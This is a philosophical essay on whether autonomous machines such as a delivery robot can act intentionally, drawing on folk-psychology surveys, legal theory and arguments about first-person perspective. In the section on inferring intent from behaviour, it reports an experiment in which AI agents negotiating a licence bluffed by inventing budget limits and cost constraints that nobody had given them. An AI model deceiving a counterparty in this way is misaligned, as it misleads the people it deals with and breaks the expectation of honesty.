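# Can autonomous machines act intentionally, if much human action has unconscious causes?

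## Intentional action, unconscious causes and the question about machines

Intentional action is what someone does on purpose, as opposed to what they do by accident or what happens to them. People make this distinction all the time, and much praise, blame and criminal law depends on it. Yet much of the behaviour they consider intentional may result from processes of which the person was unaware. This matters for how to describe autonomous machines, which are artificial systems that sense their surroundings and act on them over time in pursuit of goals, without step-by-step human control. If a human act can be intentional despite having unconscious causes, it is not obvious why a machine's act would need conscious causes to be intentional.

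A driver on her way home from work is deep in conversation with her passenger and takes her usual exit without thinking about it. Most people would probably say she took it on purpose, since she was going home and that is the way home. A delivery robot carrying a parcel along its daily route reaches a corner and takes its usual turning. Its wheels did not slip and nobody pushed it, so it did not turn by accident. But many people who accept that would still hesitate to say it turned on purpose, and it is surprisingly hard to say what the robot lacks that the driver had at that moment.

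### The vocabulary

Folk psychology is the everyday practice of explaining and predicting behaviour in terms of mental states such as beliefs, desires and intentions. People use it when they say that the driver took the exit because she wanted to get home and thought this was the way. Malle and Knobe (2001), a psychologist and a philosopher, describe it as a framework of concepts that people use to perceive, explain and change behaviour. They leave aside what desires and intentions really are.

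An intention is a state that commits an agent to doing something and guides the action. Wanting is weaker, since the driver may want to go home and also want to stop for a drink. Once she intends to go home, she has settled the matter and steers accordingly. An intention to act later is called distal, and an intention to act now is called proximal. In an example from *Folk psychology and proximal intentions* (Mele, Nadelhoffer and Khoudary, 2021), someone who means to go to the pub tomorrow has a distal intention, while someone who means to leave the office for the pub right now has a proximal one.

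The driver clearly had a distal intention to drive home when she got into the car. It is less clear whether she had a proximal intention to take the exit as she took it, and philosophers disagree about whether she needed one. Ann Bumpus thinks that people do many things intentionally, especially spontaneous things, without any relevant intention. Michael Bratman described a more moderate position, on which doing something intentionally requires intending something, but not necessarily that same thing. On this view, the driver's intention to go home might be enough.

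Mele and colleagues presented cases of this kind to 197 American adults. In one, Greg turns left at the same street on every drive to work and uses his turn signal out of habit. On a scale from 1 to 7, agreement averaged 6.07 that Greg intended to use the signal and 5.97 that he used it intentionally. In a second sample of 231 people, agreement that Greg "had an intention to do that right then" still averaged 5.62. Ordinary speakers therefore seem willing to attribute a proximal intention to a habitual driver. The result does not fully apply to the driver in conversation, though, because nothing in the story implies that Greg was unaware of signalling.

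"Intentionality" has a second meaning in philosophy, the property of being about something, and this has caused a lot of confusion. A belief that the exit is closed is about the exit, and a fear of spiders is about spiders, but people don't fear spiders on purpose. Thellman, Silvervarg and Ziemke (2017), in *Folk-Psychological Interpretation of Human vs. Humanoid Robot Behavior*, point out that research on robots uses the word in both senses. The street map in the delivery robot's memory may or may not have intentionality (aboutness). Even if it does, that doesn't settle whether the robot turns on purpose.

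"Conscious" is ambiguous too, and the usual distinction comes from the philosopher Ned Block, who drew it in the 1990s. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, as with pain. A state is access conscious if it is available for reasoning, report and the control of action. When the driver notices that she is low on fuel, tells her passenger and starts to wonder where to fill up, her information about the fuel is access conscious. Her information about the exit is harder to classify, because it controlled her hands and feet, but a minute later she might have had nothing to report about it. A robot could have something that at least resembles access consciousness, since its software can make the same stored item available to a route planner, a status report and the motors. Whether a robot could have phenomenal consciousness is a separate and much harder question.

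### What people mean by "intentionally"

Philosophers have mostly worked out the conditions for intentional action by consulting their own intuitions. In 1997, Bertram Malle and Joshua Knobe tried to identify these conditions by asking people. *Judging Mens Rea* (Malle and Nelson, 2003) describes their work.

In the first study, participants rated 20 short descriptions of behaviour from 0 (not at all intentional) to 7 (completely intentional). About half of them had first read a definition of acting intentionally as having a reason for what one does and choosing to do it. The ratings of any two participants correlated at 0.64 on average. Malle and Nelson also report a reliability of 0.99, but that is for the pooled ratings of the whole sample and rises with the number of raters, so 0.64 better indicates how closely two random people would agree. The definition had no effect on how much people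 agreed, so they seem to have already shared a concept of intentional action. In *Revisiting the folk concept of intentionality*, Chandrashekar, Chan and colleagues (2022) repeated the study with 46 and then 817 participants, having registered their plans beforehand. Agreement was again high, and they found no evidence that the definition changed the ratings.

Agreement alone does not reveal what the concept contains. For the second study 159 undergraduates wrote down what it means to say that somebody performed an action intentionally. Twenty of them offered only synonyms such as "on purpose". Two coders sorted the other answers, and four components covered 96% of the meaningful ones:

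| Component | What the agent must have | Share of definitions that mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | a decision, choice or plan to perform the act | 51% |
| Belief | thoughts about the act or its consequences beforehand | 39% |
| Desire | an outcome that the agent wants or aims at | 27% |
| Awareness | awareness of the act during the act | 23% |

No participant named all four, and none mentioned skill in their definitions. Some philosophers had included skill, and Malle and Knobe suspected that people relied on it without mentioning it. In a pilot study, 141 students read about a darts novice who hits the triple 20, a very difficult throw, on his first try and misses badly on his second. Only 16% thought he had hit it intentionally. When the novice hit it twice in a row, 55% did.

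Another experiment, with 132 students, distinguished trying to do something from doing it intentionally. David tosses a coin to decide whether he and his friends will go to the cinema, and it lands on tails. The experimenters varied whether David wanted to see the film, whether he knew that tails meant going, and whether he had practised the skill of making coins land the way he wanted. When he had both the desire and the belief, 81% of students said he had tried to make the coin land on tails, compared with 21% when he had only the desire and 31% when he had only the belief. When he had the desire, the belief and the skill, 76% said he had made it land on tails intentionally, but only 3% said so when he lacked the skill.

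Of the five components, a desire for an outcome and a belief that some action leads to it come first, and together they give rise to an intention to perform that action. These three are enough for trying. To act intentionally, the agent also needs the skill to perform the action and awareness of performing it. The driver who takes her exit has the desire, the belief and the skill, and on most views some relevant intention, but her awareness of taking it is in doubt.

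The scope of the awareness component matters a great deal for machines. Malle and Knobe used it to mean "knowing what one is doing while doing it", in the phrase that Thellman and colleagues quote. It doesn't require knowing what caused the act. Suppose a radio advertisement makes a man want a biscuit, though he paid no attention to it, and he gets up for one. He knows that he is opening the tin. On the five-component model he is doing so intentionally, even though he has no idea that the advertisement prompted him.

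People sometimes cite such background causes when they explain behavior. Malle (1997), in *People's Folk Theory of Behavior*, found that people usually explain an intentional act by the agent's reasons, meaning the beliefs and desires in light of which the agent decided to act. In about a tenth of their explanations, they instead cite what brought those reasons about. But according to Malle, a reason can explain an intentional act only if the agent is at least dimly aware of it at the time. The man in the kitchen therefore needs some inkling that he wants a biscuit, though he need not know about the advertisement.

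There is less evidence that intentional action requires awareness of the act than that it requires skill. Fewer than a quarter of the definitions mention awareness, and the coin experiment did not test it, since every version of the story implied that David was aware of what he was doing. Vekony, Mele and Rose (2020) tested it in *Intentional action without knowledge*. In one of their stories, which is close to the driver's, Suzy locks her front door as she does every morning, but she is so preoccupied with the day ahead that she is completely unaware of locking it and has to walk back from her car to check. Across five such stories, rated by 250 people on a scale from 1 to 7, agreement that Suzy acted intentionally averaged 4.88 and agreement that she was aware of the act averaged 3.05. Apparently, a fair number of participants did not believe that she was unaware. Among those who denied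 both that she knew what she was doing and that she was aware of it, the average for "intentionally" was 4.38, slightly above the midpoint of 4.

*A simple definition of ‘intentionally’ (2021)* offers a rival account with no awareness component. It proposes that people call an outcome intentional to the extent that it causally depended on how much the agent wanted it to happen, or not to happen. Its supporting studies cover the side-effect effect, in which people more readily call a harmful side effect intentional than a helpful one. The account would also explain the coin experiment without a separate skill component, because a lucky toss does not depend on what David wants. Whether the robot acts intentionally would then depend on whether anything in it amounts to wanting.

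### The parity argument

With these distinctions in place it is possible to state the argument from human beings to machines in steps.

1. Many human acts have unconscious causes.
2. Many of these acts are intentional all the same.
3. So an act can be intentional without having conscious causes.
4. So a machine's lack of conscious causes does not by itself stop its acts from being intentional.

Each step can be denied. Step 1 is trivially true if it means only that people are unaware of some of what their neurons do, since that holds for every act, even the most carefully considered. For the argument to work, step 1 must mean that in many acts no conscious state plays the relevant causal role. That is a disputed empirical claim, and the dispute centres on the experiments of Benjamin Libet and his successors.

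Some philosophers would object to step 2 because they hold that nobody does anything intentionally without knowing that they are doing it. Vekony and colleagues cite Stuart Hampshire, Eric Marcus and a reading of Elizabeth Anscombe for this view. If the driver really did not know that she was taking the exit, these philosophers would deny that she took it intentionally. But their view allows that the man at the biscuit tin acts intentionally, because he knows what he is doing and is ignorant only of what started it. The argument therefore does not need cases in which people are unaware of their own acts, and it is probably safer without them.

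An experiment by Malle raises a different doubt about step 2. Malle gave people descriptions of behaviours that might or might not be intentional, such as driving above the speed limit, together with an explanation. People judged the speeding intentional when the explanation cited the driver's reasons, but unintentional when it cited a mere cause. This suggests that an unconscious cause doesn't stop an act from being intentional if it works through the agent's reasons, as the advertisement does when it produces a desire for a biscuit. But an unconscious cause that takes the place of a reason may well make the act unintentional in most people's eyes.

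The move to step 3 assumes that an act with unconscious causes has no conscious ones, but an act can have both. The driver may have turned the wheel out of habit, yet she had consciously decided to go home earlier, and years ago she consciously learned the route. Someone could hold that habitual acts are intentional only because they result from earlier conscious decisions. A robot's habits don't result from conscious decisions of its own (its designers' decisions are another matter), so on this view the driver's act is intentional and the robot's is not. To block this reply, a defender of the argument has to find intentional human acts with no conscious cause anywhere in the relevant history, or else explain why a conscious past should make no difference to whether a present act is intentional.

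Step 4 follows only if the same conditions for intentional action apply to people and machines. The human examples all come from creatures that are conscious in general, whatever they are attending to at the moment. Perhaps unconscious causes can produce intentional acts only in such creatures, and I know of no way to rule this out from the definitions alone.

The comparison can also run the other way.

 

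In *Theoretical foundations for the responsibility of autonomous agents*, Hage makes a parallel argument that if human beings can be held responsible for what they do, autonomous agents can in principle be held responsible too. An earlier version, *Should Autonomous Agents Be Liable for What They Do?* (Hage, 2016), states the condition on which this depends, namely that human beings can bear responsibility even if they are like autonomous agents. Hage defends that condition, but a reader who rejects it could accept the likeness and conclude that neither people nor machines are responsible. Someone who gives enough weight to unconscious causes could similarly conclude that neither acts intentionally.

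Even if every step of the parity argument holds, it shows only that a lack of conscious causes does not rule out intentional action. A tile that slides off a roof also lacks conscious causes, but it does not fall on purpose, because it has no desires, beliefs or intentions. The argument does not establish whether the delivery robot has any of these. And if the everyday concept of intentional action requires an agent to know what it is doing, a machine still has to meet that requirement.

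### Three questions about the robot

The question "Did the robot turn on purpose?" combines three questions that need different evidence. One is what people say about machines. Researchers can answer it with surveys and recordings of ordinary talk, and they may find that people readily describe the robot as trying to get round a pram. People can say this without believing it. Thellman and colleagues give the example of a Donald Duck cartoon, whose viewers understand that Donald is angry with the chipmunks who are after his pancakes, without supposing that Donald exists. The philosopher Daniel Dennett uses the term "intentional stance" for predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. A person can take that stance towards a robot while doubting that it has beliefs or desires.

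Another question is whether the everyday concept of intentional action allows for machines. People's remarks are imperfect evidence about this because, as Malle and Nelson observe, people can use a word sloppily while the concept behind it stays stable. Some legal theorists think the concept excludes machines. The five-component model does not settle whether it does, because the darts player, David and the students' own definitions all concern human beings. None of the components mentions a human body or brain, which may mean that the concept is open to machines, or only that nobody considered the question in 1997.

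Surveys of what people think do not directly show whether a machine acts intentionally. Malle makes this point about people, whose folk theory shapes how they think about behaviour but does not guarantee that their beliefs about a particular behaviour are true. To find out whether the delivery robot intended to turn left, someone would have to examine how it works to see whether it contains a state that commits it to turning and guides it round the corner, or whether its wheels simply respond to whatever the sensors register at that moment.

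## The view that everyday psychology leaves machines out

In 2017 the philosophers of law Bartosz Brożek and Marek Jakubiec argued that whether a machine is an agent depends on how people understand action, and that people's present understanding leaves machines out. On this view, looking inside the delivery robot would not settle whether it is an agent. Brożek and Jakubiec were asking whether an autonomous machine could itself be legally responsible for what it does, but their answer rests almost entirely on folk psychology, so it also bears on whether machines can act intentionally.

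### Between restrictivism and permissivism

Brożek and Jakubiec place their view between two extremes, one of which is restrictivism. Restrictivists hold that no machine, however intelligent, can be legally responsible, because machines lack intentions, free will, consciousness or some other property that responsibility requires. In *On the legal responsibility of artificially intelligent agents*, Waltermann (2021) sets out the argument: nothing that lacks certain characteristics can be legally responsible, artificially intelligent entities lack them, and so they cannot be legally responsible. She does not attribute the strict version to any particular author, but she finds it implicit in much writing on AI and law.

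Brożek and Jakubiec object that restrictivists assume too much about what really exists. People take one another's intentions and free will for granted, without testing whether they are real, until they find evidence to the contrary, such as that somebody acted under coercion.

Permissivists hold that lawmakers can make anything a legal agent, even a stone or a comet. This view has some historical support, since legal systems have denied standing to slaves and children and have granted it to the Whanganui River in New Zealand. Brożek and Jakubiec agree that a parliament could pass such a law for robots, but the concepts people use make them doubt that it would ever work in practice.

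### Three ways of describing an act

They distinguish three conceptual schemes for human behaviour. The folk-psychological scheme is the familiar one of beliefs, desires and intentions. In the scientific scheme, psychologists and neuroscientists look for underlying mechanisms, many of them unconscious. Their example is Jonathan Haidt's theory that moral judgements come from automatic intuitions. The legal scheme borrows most of its concepts from folk psychology, as when a criminal court asks whether the defendant acted knowingly or with intent.

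Brożek and Jakubiec grant the part of the parity argument that concerns people. They accept that most human judgements and actions may result from unconscious processes, but write that "we conceptualise them as free and intentional". People who want to understand or blame a neighbour have no access to the processes behind her actions, so they rely on folk concepts. Brożek and Jakubiec would resist extending the argument to machines because, on their account, people call human acts intentional without checking what caused them.

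To explain why the law has to follow the folk scheme, Brożek and Jakubiec use the American jurist Roscoe Pound's 1910 distinction between law in books, meaning statutes and rulings, and law in action, meaning the norms that courts actually enforce. They think a rule never becomes law in action if the people it addresses cannot understand it. They imagine a country where the Solemn Party of Eliminative Materialism wins an election and purges the criminal code of words such as "intention". The new code makes it an offence to have elevated blood pressure in the prefrontal cortex and three other parts of the brain. In place of the old rule on self-defence, it exempts anyone with an elevated oxytocin level from liability. Even if the neuroscience were flawless, nobody would know what the code prohibited.

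This is a good reason to think that lawmakers cannot replace folk concepts, but a weaker reason to think that they cannot extend them to something new. People could easily understand a rule that a robot's insurer must pay when the robot knowingly drives into somebody, whether or not they agreed that robots know things. Brożek and Jakubiec also mention tax law as an area that people often cannot follow without an adviser, yet tax authorities still enforce it.

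### Why companies are no precedent

Courts already hold companies responsible, although Brożek and Jakubiec think it would be difficult to argue that a company has intentions or free will. They argue that this doesn't show robots could be held responsible without them too, because company liability is a practical way of dealing with what human beings have done. When a patient catches an infection in hospital, for example, it may be impossible to find out whose carelessness caused it, and the hospital can afford more compensation than a nurse can, but the people who acted are still human. As Brożek and Jakubiec describe the law, German prosecutors cannot bring criminal proceedings against a company, and French and Polish courts can convict one only if they identify an individual who committed the act on its behalf. An autonomous machine acts without anyone directing it, so to hold it responsible,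 people would have to accept that the machine itself acted.

The link between a company and its people can be looser than this suggests. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) points out that American courts sometimes convict a corporation by adding together what several employees knew, so the corporation counts as knowing something that perhaps no single employee knew. It also argues that the law of several US states allows an AI system to run a limited liability company without continuous human oversight. The only person connected to such a company's acts might be whoever set it up.

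A robot's acts trace back to the people who designed and deployed it in much the same way. If such a distant connection is enough for a company, it is hard to see why it would not be enough for a robot. Brożek and Jakubiec could reply that the humans are responsible in both cases. That would preserve their conclusion that the machine is not a legal agent, but they could no longer say that companies and machines differ in this respect.

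### The case of Mr Y

The claim that folk psychology excludes machines is supported mainly by a thought experiment. Mr Y is intelligent, likeable and helpful. He behaves with dignity when his hot-headed employer mistreats him, and his friends feel sorry for him. One day they learn that he is an android. His algorithms calculate a suitable response to every social situation, read other people's faces and imitate the behaviour of someone in pain or sorrow. He is also far better at chess than his friends, though he hides it.

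Brożek and Jakubiec believe that most people would now treat Mr Y differently. They would see no point in sympathy, because he feels no pain, or in gratitude, because he gave up nothing to help and only followed his algorithms. He would be no more to blame for his actions than a falling stone that injures a passer-by. If people would not accept Mr Y as an agent, they would hardly accept machines that are less like humans.

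Brożek and Jakubiec anticipate the objection that people see intentions even in moving geometrical shapes. They reply that nobody continues to do this for long, and that children's views of robots become less animistic as they grow older. They are describing folk psychology, not arguing that people ought to exclude machines. People once treated rivers and volcanoes as actors, and Brożek and Jakubiec allow that folk psychology could change enough for robots to count as full moral and legal agents. In 2017 they thought this was still a long way off.

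Their reasons for demoting Mr Y differ, and most have little to do with whether he acts on purpose. Pain matters to whether his employer wrongs him, but a person born unable to feel pain can still act on purpose. Sacrifice matters to how much gratitude he deserves, but a millionaire who hands a stranger a coin does so intentionally, even though she gives up nothing she will notice. If a deterministic device cannot act intentionally, and determinism is true of people, then people never act intentionally either. And if Mr Y's help doesn't count because his algorithms determined it, one might say the same of what people do when unconscious processes determine it, which Brożek and Jakubiec accept may be most of the time.

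Brożek and Jakubiec also say that neither feelings towards his friends nor reason guides what Mr Y does. This is more relevant, because Malle found that people usually explain an intentional act by the agent's reasons. Mr Y would have no reasons if he had no beliefs or desires, but nothing in the story establishes that he lacks them. Brożek and Jakubiec stipulate that he imitates pain, which he could do without being in pain. But if he sees a friend struggling with a suitcase and carries it upstairs, he has actually carried it. To do that, his algorithms had to detect the friend's difficulty and select a response. These internal states may fall short of a belief and a desire, but that would need a separate argument.

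Even if people stopped regarding Mr Y as a moral agent, they might still say he carried the suitcase on purpose. Parents say a toddler threw her spoon on purpose long before they hold her morally responsible for anything. The comparison with a falling stone leaves out this possibility, since a stone neither deserves blame nor acts on purpose.

### Unconscious origins and algorithmic origins

On this account, people still call a human act intentional when it has unconscious causes, but stop calling Mr Y's acts intentional when they learn of the algorithms. It isn't obvious what justifies the difference.

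If necessity justifies using folk concepts for people, it also justifies using them for Mr Y. Brożek and Jakubiec say that in everyday life people have "no other option" but to use these concepts for one another. Mr Y's friends can't read his code. The day after they learn he is a machine, they will still want to know whether he is coming to dinner, and they will probably do best by asking themselves what he wants and what he knows about the time and place.

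Consciousness might justify it instead, since people are conscious in general and Mr Y perhaps is not. But a lack of consciousness is one of the restrictivists' grounds for excluding machines. To use this ground without becoming restrictivists, Brożek and Jakubiec would have to show that the everyday concept of intentional action requires consciousness, whatever machines are really like. They say that the ability to experience emotions is part of how people understand agency, though not the only basis for ascribing responsibility, but they don't show that people consider this ability necessary for doing something on purpose.

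People may also have developed the concept for dealing with one another and be reluctant to apply it outside their own species. Some lawmakers seem to think about legal personhood this way. *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, which draws on legislative history and conversations with US state representatives, concludes that states that count embryos but not AI as persons use genetics as the criterion. Mr Y would fail that test however he behaved and whatever he felt. Such reluctance might explain why people would refuse to say that he acts on purpose, but it gives them no reason to think they are right.

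Brożek and Jakubiec predict how people would react to Mr Y but don't measure it. A simple survey would not be enough to test this, because his friends learn several things at once: he isn't human, he feels nothing and he runs on deterministic algorithms. Researchers would have to vary these separately. They would also need separate questions about whether he helped on purpose and whether he deserves thanks.

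The answers might depend on where the researchers asked. Brożek and Jakubiec cite work by Michael Morris and Kaiping Peng (1994) on newspaper reports of mass murder to show that folk psychology varies between cultures. Chinese reporters at *The World Journal* stressed the killer's circumstances, such as his recent dismissal, while reporters at *The New York Times* stressed his character, such as his short temper. This difference in how people explain a human killer is a reason to be careful about predicting what "most of us" would think of an android.

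### Hage's alternative

Jaap Hage shares the idea that intentions depend on attribution, but he draws nearly the opposite conclusion. He thinks science offers no support for the realist view that intentions exist whether or not anyone notices them. Physical events have physical causes, and he doesn't see how an intention, as a conscious experience, could move a muscle. On his attributivist view, people attribute intentions to themselves because they experience their own acts as intended, and they attribute them to others by analogy. When somebody does something understandable and no outside force seems to be at work, observers assume that she meant to do it.

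On this account, people could in theory attribute an intention to a dog, an organisation or a robot, so for Hage the question is whether doing so is desirable. He thinks it is for some machines, because the best way to predict that a self-driving car will take a detour is to consider where it is going and what it knows about roadworks. Similarly, he thinks it makes sense to hold a person or a machine liable if doing so has good consequences, such as a machine behaving more carefully because it takes its possible liability into account. In 2017 Hage knew of no working system that could do this, though he thought it quite likely that someone could already build one.

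Brożek and Jakubiec accept much of this but deny that lawmakers can attribute agency wherever it would be useful, since the public has to understand the result. Waltermann, who is closer to Hage, argues that there is no "real" agency for the law to match, and that lawmakers therefore have more freedom than many people suppose.

Hage's case against realism may be too quick, however. He concedes that intentions likely have counterparts in the brain and that these brain states affect what the body does. A brain state that commits someone to an act and guides it could be the intention, and scientists could in principle discover it. His argument would then count only against intentions understood as conscious experiences. A passenger who takes the intentional stance might predict the car's detour perfectly even if nothing in the car functions as an intention.

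Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant, also writing in 2017, opposed legal personhood for machines on practical grounds. That February the European Parliament had asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", responsible for the damage they cause. Bryson and her colleagues regard legal personality as a fiction that lawmakers can confer on anything, in whole or in part. The International Court of Justice, for instance, recognised the United Nations as an international person without giving it all the rights and duties of a state. Bryson and her colleagues see no conceptual obstacle to electronic persons, but they worry about accountability. Some earlier legal persons lacked the money to meet their obligations, and others had money but could not be held to account. People harmed by a robot might face the same problems, and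 the paper finds no moral need that would justify the risk. These objections would apply even if robots had intentions, so they are not evidence that robots lack them.

### Inferring intent from behaviour

Gervais and Nay also reject legal personhood for machines, but they think lawyers can treat a machine's conduct as intentional without it. They argue that courts have always worked with outward signs of intent. In *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a Virginia case from 1954, a man claimed he had agreed to sell his farm only as a joke. The court held him to the sale because his words and conduct had reasonably conveyed that he was serious. In criminal trials, too, courts usually infer intent from the circumstances. Someone who keeps pursuing a goal and changes tactics when something gets in the way appears to be acting on purpose, and Gervais and Nay say AI agents increasingly behave like this.

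In one of their two experiments, an AI agent had to build a working web server with a login system while the experimenters introduced up to four kinds of failure, such as missing software and corrupted settings. The agent did not switch to a different goal in any of the 50 trials, even when it gave up. It rarely repeated a failed command and usually tried something else, occasionally a different programming language. It succeeded most often when all four kinds of failure occurred together, apparently because small repairs could not work and it had to start over.

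In the other experiment, two agents negotiated a software licence 100 times and reached agreement every time. They bluffed, claiming budget limits and cost constraints that nobody had given them. Gervais and Nay say that none of this establishes consciousness or moral agency. They also disclose that an AI coding tool, Claude Code, set up and ran the experiments and did the preliminary evaluation with minimal human steering. An independent team should repeat the experiments before anyone relies on the details.

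Nay also has a commercial interest in the subject. He founded and runs Norm Ai (Stanford Law School, *John Nay*), which sells legal AI agents that companies also use to supervise other AI agents (Norm Ai, 2026). *The Phantom Agent* recommends audits and warns that companies may face liability if they fail to test their agents in high-risk settings. Stricter rules of this kind could well increase demand for his company's products.

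Under Gervais and Nay's proposal, developers, deployers and users stay responsible. The public would not have to accept a machine as a legal agent, so the proposal largely avoids Brożek and Jakubiec's worry that such a law would exist only in books. But we would learn less about the machine from it than the phrase "artificial intentionality" suggests. Courts would weigh five factors: the system's autonomy, its persistence towards a goal, whether its design leads people to rely on it, how opaque it is, and where its owners use it. Only autonomy and persistence have much to do with whether the system acts on purpose. Having workings that are hard to reconstruct, or children as users, does not make a system more likely to intend something.

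Persistence is better evidence, but it may show less in a machine than in a person. When a burglar finds the front door locked and tries a window, a judge can infer that he meant to get in. The judge already assumes that the burglar has intentions and only has to work out which one he had. Whether the AI agent has any intentions is still in dispute.

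## The view that machines have no intentions of their own

Some philosophers think that machines have no intentions at all, for reasons that do not depend on how people describe machines. If they are right, the delivery robot would not intend anything even if everyone said it turned on purpose and a parliament wrote that into law.

### Baker on the first-person perspective

The American philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker (1981), in *Why Computers Can't Act*, gave a short argument:

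1. Only a being that can form intentions is an agent.
2. Only a being with an irreducible first-person perspective can form intentions.
3. Machines have no such perspective.
4. So machines are not agents.

She regarded the first premise as a definition and relied on Hector-Neri Castañeda for the second. He held that to intend something is to be disposed to think, and endorse, a thought such as "I shall do A". The thinker need not put the thought into words, but he has to think of himself as himself. If Jones intends to go home, he must think of going home as something he himself will do, not just as something done by somebody who happens to be Jones.

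Baker used "irreducible" to mean that no name or description can replace the "I" in such a thought. Her example is J. Johnson, a multimillionaire whom kidnappers hit on the head and abandon. He loses his memory, finds work on a sheep farm and reads in the newspaper about the missing millionaire. He now believes that J. Johnson is wealthy, but not that he himself is. Later he wins the state lottery and reads that Johnson's business empire has collapsed, so he believes that he is wealthy and that J. Johnson is not. Since he can believe that J. Johnson is wealthy without believing that he himself is, and the reverse, these are different beliefs, even though both are about the same man.

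One of Baker's two main reasons for thinking that machines lack this perspective is that a programmer could not supply it. A program turns input into output by rules, and she thought no rule leads from facts about a person to that person's knowledge that the facts are about him. Oedipus knew that someone had killed Laius at a crossroads and that he himself had killed a man at a crossroads, but he did not conclude that he was Laius's killer. Baker reasoned that if people who already have first-person beliefs follow no rule in acquiring more of them, there can hardly be a rule that would give a machine its first.

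Baker's other reason is that people cannot be wrong about whom they mean by "I". When Smith says "I have heartburn", she may be having a heart attack, but she cannot be wrong about whose chest it is. Baker imagines a computer, Q, that answers questions about itself and another computer, R. It answers correctly when the question calls for a name, but when the question calls for "I", it always answers as if it were R. She concludes that a computer uses "I" as just another name, which it can misapply.

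The second reason is weaker. Q shows that an engineer could build a machine that misuses "I", but some toddlers say "you" when they mean themselves, and nobody concludes that they can never have a first-person perspective. Baker limits the immunity to the typical use of "I" by self-conscious beings, so applying it to Q would require already knowing whether Q is self-conscious.

Machines can also get into J. Johnson's situation. Suppose a depot sends all its robots a message that unit 7 is blocking a fire door. The delivery robot is unit 7, but a fault has erased its record of its own number, so it stores the message as news about another robot and stays where it is. Then it sees its casing reflected in a shop window, reads the number, identifies unit 7 as the robot whose wheels it controls, and moves. "Unit 7 is blocking the door" and "I am blocking the door" therefore have different effects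 in the robot. Baker claimed that there is no such difference for a computer, and she suspected that computers generally could not solve problems of this kind.

Baker could reply that the robot is still not self-conscious. But she had granted, for the sake of argument, that computers have internal states with propositional content, and she used "conceiving of one's thoughts as one's own" in a similarly weak sense. It is therefore hard to say what the robot lacks, except perhaps experience. But her argument was supposed to work without settling whether machines have experiences.

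### Berkich's reply

Don Berkich (2018), in *Machine Intentions*, points out that Baker's title, which says that computers can't act, is stronger than her conclusion that machines are not agents, since the conclusion allows that they might be agents one day. He therefore strengthens the third premise to say that machines necessarily lack a first-person perspective, and he spells out how the steps connect. On his reconstruction, an original agent must be able to form intentions, which requires a first-person perspective, which in turn requires self-consciousness. A machine runs on a program, so it only transforms discrete input by rules, and nothing that works in this way is self-conscious. A machine can therefore be at most a derived agent, which extends the agency of its designer.

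Berkich denies that intentions require self-consciousness, and he doesn't claim that anyone knows how to program it. He appeals to Donald Davidson's account, on which someone does A with the intention of doing B when she favours doing B, believes that by doing A she will do B, and does A because of this attitude and belief. These must also cause the act in the right way. Suppose Smith boards a plane marked "London", meaning to fly to London in England. The plane is bound for London, Ontario, but a hijacker diverts it to England. Smith's beliefs and wishes got him onto the plane, and he ended up where he wanted to be, but only by accident.

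Davidson's account does not mention the thought "I shall". Baker might answer that the belief must still be first-personal, since the agent has to believe that she herself will do B. Berkich replies that the belief can be about the agent without the agent thinking of itself as "I". In that case the agent needs to represent itself, as the robot does on its map, but need not be self-conscious. Cappelen and Dever (2017), in *Action Without the First Person Perspective*, go further and argue that one can explain some actions without citing any first-person attitudes.

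Berkich also gives his own example of a caveman called Thog, who would lose seconds and probably his life if he had to think "I shall climb this tree to avoid the saber-toothed tiger" before he climbed it. This is not much of a problem for Baker, because on Castañeda's account an intention is a disposition. Thog can have the intention without thinking the words, as long as he is the kind of creature that could think them.

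Dogs are a bigger problem for Baker's view. In 1981 she allowed that dogs do things intentionally in some sense, but she denied them full agency because they cannot entertain propositions. In later work, which Berkich describes, she distinguished a robust first-person perspective, which only persons have, from a rudimentary one that infants and dogs have. She gave this example of a dog's practical reasoning: "Want bone; bone is buried over there; so, dig over there." The dog needs no concept of itself, because it is automatically at the centre of its world. The delivery robot is at the centre of its map in much the same way. So if the dog digs on purpose, lacking a concept of itself cannot be what stops the robot from turning on purpose.

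Berkich also objects that Baker's idea of programming is too narrow. He compares it to a toy car that could follow only the routes cut into its plastic disks. Machines with sensors and learning algorithms pick up information that no programmer gave them. For example, mission control told the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity where to go, but the rovers built their own maps and compared routes by their obstacles and slopes. Berkich calls this intention-formation "of the crudest sort" and admits that someone would still have to show that a computer can have beliefs and desires.

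But a learning machine still follows rules, including rules for how it learns. The rovers therefore show that not everything in a machine comes from its programmer, but they don't show that rule-following can produce self-consciousness. Baker argues that it can't, because nobody can state a rule for becoming self-conscious. Yet children become self-conscious, and nobody can state a rule for that either. Berkich notes that Baker never explained precisely how they do it.

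### Borrowed meaning and borrowed goals

The rovers chose their own routes to a destination that people had chosen. Some philosophers see this dependence on people as the main problem with attributing intentions to machines. They hold that an intention must, in its own right, be about an act and aim at a goal. A machine's states, they argue, are about things only because designers and users interpret them that way, and the machine has goals only because people wanted something done. They conclude that any intentions found in the machine belong to those people.

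The half of this argument that concerns aboutness comes mainly from John Searle. In his 1980 thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers Chinese questions by matching symbols according to a rulebook. His answers make sense to the Chinese speakers outside, but he understands none of them. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. He held that a computer's symbols, like words on a page, have only derived intentionality (aboutness), which comes from the people who use them.

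Deborah Johnson makes the part of the argument about goals, which Fabio Tollon discusses in the Hungarian Philosophical Review's *Artificial Intelligence* (2019). She thinks a search engine differs from a hammer because its makers built their aims into it. But this also keeps the program's "reasons" for doing what it does tied to its makers' reasons.

Derived aboutness describes a book well, but the robot's map less convincingly. If everyone forgot how to read both, the book's words would be only marks on paper, but the map would still guide the robot round the corner, and the robot would still correct it on finding the road closed. Also, some theories of aboutness don't require an interpreter. *Searle and the "deep unconscious" (1996)* uses one by Ruth Millikan, who explains what a state is about by its proper function, roughly what earlier states of that kind did that caused the kind to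 survive. A bee's dance is about where the nectar is because dances that sent other bees to nectar helped bees to reproduce, without the bees or anyone else having to interpret them.

Human goals have outside origins too. Evolution made people want sugar, and parents shape what their children want. Suppose a couple raise their daughter to want to be a doctor. Her ambition came from them, but it is hers, and when she stays up late studying, she does so on purpose. She may be able to question the ambition and drop it, which many machines cannot do with their goals. That is a real difference, but it concerns what she can do with the goal now rather than where it came from, and an engineer could presumably build a machine that revises its goals.

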